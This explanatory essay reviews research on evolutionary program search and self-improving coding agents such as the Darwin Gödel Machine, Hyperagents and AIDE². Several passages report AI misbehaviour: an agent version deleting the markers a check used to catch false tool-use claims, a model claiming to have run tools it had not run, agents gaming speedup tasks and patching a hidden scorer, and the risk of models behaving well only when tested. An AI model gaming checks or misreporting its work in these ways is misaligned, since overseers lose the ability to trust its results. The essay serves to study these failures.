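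They compared both baselines with purpose-built systems under equal limits on money, time or number of programs. The last two columns count the tasks on which each baseline did at least as well as the purpose-built system.

| Tasks | Limit per task | Purpose-built system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve | $20 of model use | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
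| 10 machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 programming contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The margins on the mathematical problems were mostly small, and each method did better on some of them. On a problem about spreading points so that no three form a small triangle, sequential sampling scored 0.0365 and ShinkaEvolve 0.0356. On one inequality, ShinkaEvolve scored 0.8955 and sequential sampling 0.8795. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so luck could have decided several of these comparisons. Careless use of ShinkaEvolve is a less likely explanation, since Risi works at Sakana AI, Gideoni was an intern there, and Lange helped with the runs.

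Changes to the setup mattered more than the choice of search method. With its default prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known circle packing in all three runs. Without the prompt's expert hints, it did so in one of three. On another problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three of their methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation, which a person had to devise, improved the bound by about twenty times as much as the earlier searches had.

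Better proposals may also improve these systems more efficiently than better selection. Yang and colleagues compared TurboEvolve with three other evolutionary systems on equal budgets, over five runs each. TurboEvolve had the best result on 15 of 16 combinations of task and model. One of its main changes is asking the model for several distinct programs in a single request. On one problem, this produced a 4.85% better average score than separate requests for nearly the same number of programs. Yang and colleagues did not compare TurboEvolve with plain sampling.

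### Do the results conflict?

The papers' results on circle packing agree more than their titles suggest. In the $20 comparison, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. Independent sampling, which starts afresh each time, reached 2.632, and Lange and colleagues had also found it worse. Sequential sampling, which shows the model earlier programs, closed nearly all of the gap by reaching 2.63590, and it matched ShinkaEvolve when given a larger budget. Much of the advantage in the ablation therefore probably came from building on earlier programs, and little of it from choosing those programs by score.

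The two conflict over how widely the result applies. In the programming contests, even independent sampling usually beat weighted selection, which is evidence against the claim that weighted selection is better across tasks.

A rough calculation suggests that cumulative selection should matter most when the model's first draft lacks many of the improvements a problem needs. AlphaEvolve's matrix result took 15 mutations, and the first proposals in TurboEvolve's circle packing succeeded about one time in eleven. If a problem needs 15 separate improvements, each with a one in eleven chance, a search that keeps every success needs about 15 × 11 = 165 tests. A search that starts afresh each time needs all 15 in the same program, which takes about 11^15, or 4 × 10^15 tests. If the model already knows 13 of the improvements and puts them in its first draft, the first search needs about 22 tests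 and the second about 121, and 121 programs take little compute to test.

On this view, plain sampling competes well because today's models can write most of a good solution in one attempt. Selection should matter more when the solution is further from anything the model has learned. The sphere problem in 11 dimensions may be such a case. Both baselines reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve 402, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its higher result may not be due to selection. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work in which a very simple evolutionary system competed with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

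### Fifteen fresh attempts

In August 2026, Smith registered a plan for a more controlled set of ablations before running them. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Smith had built an agent that followed the scientific method by writing hypotheses, predictions and reviews of what went wrong, and then tested ten versions of it with different parts removed or changed. Each version had ten runs of 15 scored attempts. For comparison, Smith calculated the expected best score of 15 programs that the same model wrote from scratch, each without seeing the others.

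Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the fresh programs. The full scientific routine did clearly worse than the fresh programs and used seven to eight times as much text. A minimal loop did best, with a prompt containing only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and the last attempt.

| Method | Average best score in 15 attempts, practice data | Best program's score on separate test data |
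|---|---|---|
| Full scientific routine | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Fresh programs | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 0.874 |

The minimal loop lost its lead on the test data, where the three methods were practically equal. Three open evolutionary systems scored about the same, between 0.85 and 0.86, though one modified run of CodeEvolve reached 0.882. Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample and recombine what they already learned in training. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task and one model, GLM-4.7. The experiment also varied the agent's instructions rather than the method of selecting parents from a population, so it doesn't contradict ShinkaEvolve's ablation. It does support Gideoni and colleagues' finding that elaborate methods often add less than their designers suppose.

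### When selection favours the wrong program

Selection also magnifies any fault in the evaluator. In one of Smith's runs, the practice score kept rising while the score on the test data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, because the later programs had adapted to quirks of the practice data. Test scores can also fall without repeated editing. Smith picked the program with the best practice score from increasingly large pools of fresh programs, and in one of two collections, the chosen program did worse on the test data as the pool grew. That collection contained a flawed program with an inflated practice score, which a larger pool was more likely to include.

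Random error in the scores has a similar effect. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, another system called ADAS, and independent sampling to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with several calls to a small language model. Each search scored its candidates on only about 100 answers, so the winners were often just lucky. Their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions, and all of them did worse than a simple vote over repeated answers. When the researchers retested the leading candidates from independent sampling more thoroughly before choosing one, they found a procedure about as good as a vote over ten answers.

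## Can a system improve itself by testing changes to its own code?

AlphaEvolve improves other programs but does not change the program that runs its own search. Since 2025, several groups have built coding agents that rewrite their own code and keep the changes that pass a test. These agents have become much better at programming, but there is less evidence that they have become better at improving themselves.

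Such an agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo than changing the model's weights, though improvements made by changing the weights are more stable. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its main successors change only the scaffold.

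### Replacing the proof with a test

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, but nobody can produce such a proof for a real coding agent. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a tool for running tests, may lead the language model using it to make mistakes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

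Their starting agent was deliberately simple. It had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a tool that could only view or overwrite whole files. In the main experiment, each new version came about as follows:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
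3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% and ranks among the top two, it attempts another 140.
5. Every copy that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score.

The search thus discards only broken versions, which were about half of those it made. A low score makes a version less likely to become a parent, but doesn't exclude it. The weight of each version is

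w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. A version that solves half its tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05. A version that solves only 20% and has no offspring gets 0.047, so the search is almost as likely to pick it.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. A separate run used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The gain on the whole benchmark is more reliable, because the search favoured versions that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

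The changes were sensible engineering improvements. Later versions could view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at each task and had a language model choose the best, so some of the gain probably came from using more computation per task, much as RandOpt gained from voting.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench version solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But with either Claude 3.5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best Polyglot version solved only about three more of Polyglot's 225 tasks than the starting agent. Much of what the search found on Polyglot may have worked around weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

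### What did self-editing contribute?

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed or changed:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

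In the third row, the editor stays the same even as the programs it produces improve. This search still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so about three fifths of the improvement did not require self-modification.

The last row is for a setup with no archive and almost no selection, since any version that still works replaces its parent. Informed edits achieved little in that setup because one bad change handicapped every later version. With the archive, the search could return to an older version or continue with a line that had temporarily got worse. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench version scored below their parents.

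The most direct sign of better self-improvement is the share of new versions that could still edit code, which was 51% in the full machine and 33% when the starting agent made every edit. However, the searches ran for the same number of rounds on different budgets. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 when the starting agent made every edit. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full machine's run three times on Polyglot and got similar results, but they report no repeats for the reduced versions.

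The system could not change the language models' weights, the rule for choosing parents, the archive, the tests or the procedure by which o1 proposed improvements. The design also assumes that an agent that scores better at programming will be better at reprogramming itself.

### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) dispute that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which describes a mismatch between an agent's coding score and its potential for further improvement. A mule shows a similar mismatch, since it may work harder than either parent but almost never has offspring. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges each version of an agent by its *clade*, meaning that version and all its descendants.

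*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the search chooses which version to extend. The search counts the tasks solved and failed by each clade, which is a version and all its descendants. Because the clade's true success rate is uncertain, the search draws a plausible rate for each clade at random and favours the highest. Suppose version A solves 12 of 20 tasks but its descendants solve only 20 of 80, while version B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 52 of 80. A's clade has solved 32% and B's 60%, so the search will nearly always extend B, although A itself solved more tasks than B.

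The search also has to divide its budget between testing existing versions and making new ones. It makes a new version only when the total number of tests, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of versions. With a power of 0.5, for example, 100 tests allow about 10 versions and 400 allow about 20.

Judging a system by its clade, meaning the system and its descendants, resembles the success-story algorithm, which credits a change for the improvements that follow it. But the descendants may succeed because the system's design left more room for improvement, rather than because it was good at editing code.

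Two later systems let one branch of the family learn from another. In Group-Evolving Agents (2026), a group of agents shares its experience and evolves together. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley-Gödel rule for choosing parents but changes what the editor sees. In the earlier machines, the editor saw one failed attempt at one task. Now it can also see one agent's attempts at two tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task.

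Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model in which a task depends on several features of the scaffold. Suppose a failed task depends on ten features and one of them is faulty. An editor that picks one of the ten at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task has the same cause and shares only three features with the first, the chance rises to one in three. This works only if the failures have a common cause; otherwise, the comparison can point to the wrong features.

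The Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% with the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) also reports SWE-bench scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine, each on 60 tasks. These scores do not establish steady progress from the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0%, because the machines used different language models. A score on 60 tasks also has a typical random error of about six points.

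These results show that the systems became better at programming. They may also show better methods of improvement, but if so, people made those methods better. Neither the Huxley-Gödel Machine nor the Mendel Gödel Machine invented its own rule for choosing parents or comparing failures.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main restrictions. Their agent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that can rewrite the whole program, including itself. This matters most outside programming, where getting better at a task, such as writing poems, need not make an agent better at rewriting its code.

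The researchers ran the system on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. The system started at 0% because its answers were in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks reached 59%, but the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

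The agents also changed how they made improvements. They added both code that tracked scores over time and a memory for lessons from earlier versions. One entry recorded that a recent version had started accepting 94% of papers and needed correcting.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such changes made the agents better at making improvements by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the part that does the rewriting unchanged and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. The table shows the median gain in accuracy over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

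| What the researchers transferred from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the part that performs tasks | 0.10 |
| Only the part that rewrites the program | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

This is the best evidence so far that an agent of this kind can become better at improving, because the test holds the improver fixed and measures what it produces. The adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test. Still, 0.62 probably overstates the difference in skill, because the starting grader scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, a fault the improver had already learned to fix on the paper task.

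The advantage also shrank over time. When Zhang and colleagues let every editable part keep changing for 200 rounds, agents with transferred parts reached 0.64 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Earlier self-improvement helped the agents at first but did not clearly raise the score they eventually reached. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

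### AIDE² and the agent that did the editing

The company Weco applied the idea to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco's system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a small model or writing a scheduling algorithm. It sees a public score while it works, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the new version if its solutions do better on hidden data. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so a version cannot win by using more resources.

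In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose all 100 versions were equally good and their grades differed only by luck. The second version would have a one in two chance of setting a new record, the third a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of new records is then

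1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The three runs averaged 4.3. The evidence for the improvements has to come from elsewhere, though this average does not mean they were luck.

The final version beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, and it matched or beat Weco's production agent on them. The most convincing result is on a weather-forecasting program, a type of problem absent from the search. Two improved versions found the same family of changes in all three of their runs, while the starting agent and the production agent each found a comparable solution at most once. But progress was not steady, and the version from round 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

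AIDE² produced a better research agent, but this was not self-improvement in the strict sense, because Weco's production agent did all the rewriting in the main run and never changed. This setup resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed editor.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step in what they call an *ignition test*. They put the version from round 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the production agent, running each three times for 50 rounds. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The new agent seemed to reach that level sooner, in about 20 rounds instead of 40, but they call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much. More runs would have been too expensive.

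### The cost of finding out what works

Testing usually costs more than proposing changes. Running one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 versions could still edit code, so testing each of them on 60 tasks would account for roughly $14,000 of the $22,000 total. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* explores how to score edits before running them, so that predictions could replace some of the tests.

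Small improvements are especially expensive to detect. Suppose one version solves 50% of tasks and another 52%. It takes about 5,000 tests of each version, or about $29,000 per version at the same prices, for that difference to be twice its typical random error. Testing both on the same tasks reduces the number, but SWE-bench Verified, the checked collection these experiments use, has only 500 tasks. A search with a smaller budget will often keep a worse version that scored higher by luck. In AIDE², that version then becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

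Testing changes does not help if every version fails. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a frozen language model rewrite its own scaffold for several text-based games. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four games of moderate difficulty but did not improve on the hardest, which was based on the dungeon game NetHack. Zhou attributes this failure to the model's lack of ability to play the game and to scores that gave too little information about which changes helped. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU also had the second problem.

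Zhou also cites evidence that evolved scaffolds can overfit badly and may do no better than the original agent given more attempts. Gideoni and colleagues similarly found that simple sampling often matches elaborate code evolution.

### When a version beats the test

An imperfect test rewards any change that raises the score, including changes that defeat the test's purpose. The Darwin Gödel Machine provided an example when its designers used it to reduce false reports of tool use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run a tool it had not run, and described the results. To detect this, a check compared the model's text with markers that the agent's code added whenever it used a tool.

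One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the false reports. Another got a perfect score after only two edits because it stopped adding the markers that the check needed to detect false reports, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This cheat was easier to reach than a real solution, and selection on the score alone would have favored it.

Blind search also games tests, so gaming a test requires no understanding of it. Joel Lehman and many colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, a system for repairing programs had to fix a faulty sorting routine. It produced a routine that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another, a program deleted the file of correct answers and then produced no output, so the comparison found no difference.

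The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that had sped up. Organisms evolved that did not copy themselves under the test conditions but copied quickly once they were back in the main population. When he made the test conditions look like the normal ones, organisms evolved that sped up only at random, so some of them passed the test.

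Hidden tests prevent the simplest form of cheating, in which a program contains the answers to particular questions. They also reduce other kinds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the code that checked for false reports, and found that gaming was more common when they left it visible. But hiding the code did not prevent the perfect score, because the agent still controlled the logs that the code examined.

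A hidden test can also influence the search indirectly. In the main SWE-bench experiment, o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the resulting changes and found no sign of memorised answers. AIDE² kept its hidden data away from the research agents, but the agent that rewrote them had access to every grade. The four outside benchmarks matter because, over 99 rewrites, a search can adapt to a hidden test from its grades alone.

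Srikanth and colleagues measured gaming separately, on a kind of task that the search had not used: speeding up short routines for graphics chips. They then put the routines into complete training programs to see whether the speedup survived. They classed 55% of cases as gaming for the starting agent and 32% for the final version, although the search had never selected for honesty. Weco's production agent gamed in 39% of cases, but with only 38 cases, that is only about three more than the final version.

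In AIDE², a hidden scoring program crashed on all its cases if any single case failed, and the final version of the agent added a patch that prevented this. The patch was useful, but it shows that the agent's code could affect a test meant to judge it from outside. With the same access, a later version might have made the test easier to pass.

### Breeding and open competition

Researchers decide which versions of these agents survive, as a farmer decides which animals to breed. A 2026 article on evolvable AI in the journal *PNAS*, co-authored by the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, contrasts this breeding under human control with open competition among AI systems. In open competition, the systems best at getting copied become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. The parasites in Tierra spread this way, although Ray never selected for them.

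One reply is that whoever sets the selection criteria can favour docility over aggression or independence. Dogs and cattle are much easier to handle than their wild ancestors. In an experiment begun in Siberia in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues bred the tamest silver foxes in each generation, and within about ten generations some of the foxes sought out human contact.

Belyaev's breeding of docile foxes is a good reply to anyone who thinks that selection always produces dangerous systems, but the reply depends on being able to measure docility. The foxes could not tell which behaviour the experimenters were testing for. Ofria also had full control over the breeding of his digital organisms, but he got organisms that replicated slowly only during the test. A capable language model may be much better than the foxes or the digital organisms at recognising a test, so selecting for docile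 behaviour could favour models that behave well only when they detect one.

The reply also doesn't apply once nobody controls the criteria. Commercial use lies between breeding and open competition. Customers choose which agents to keep and developers choose which to copy, but they mostly choose agents that are useful or cheap. No one person decides what the whole process favours.
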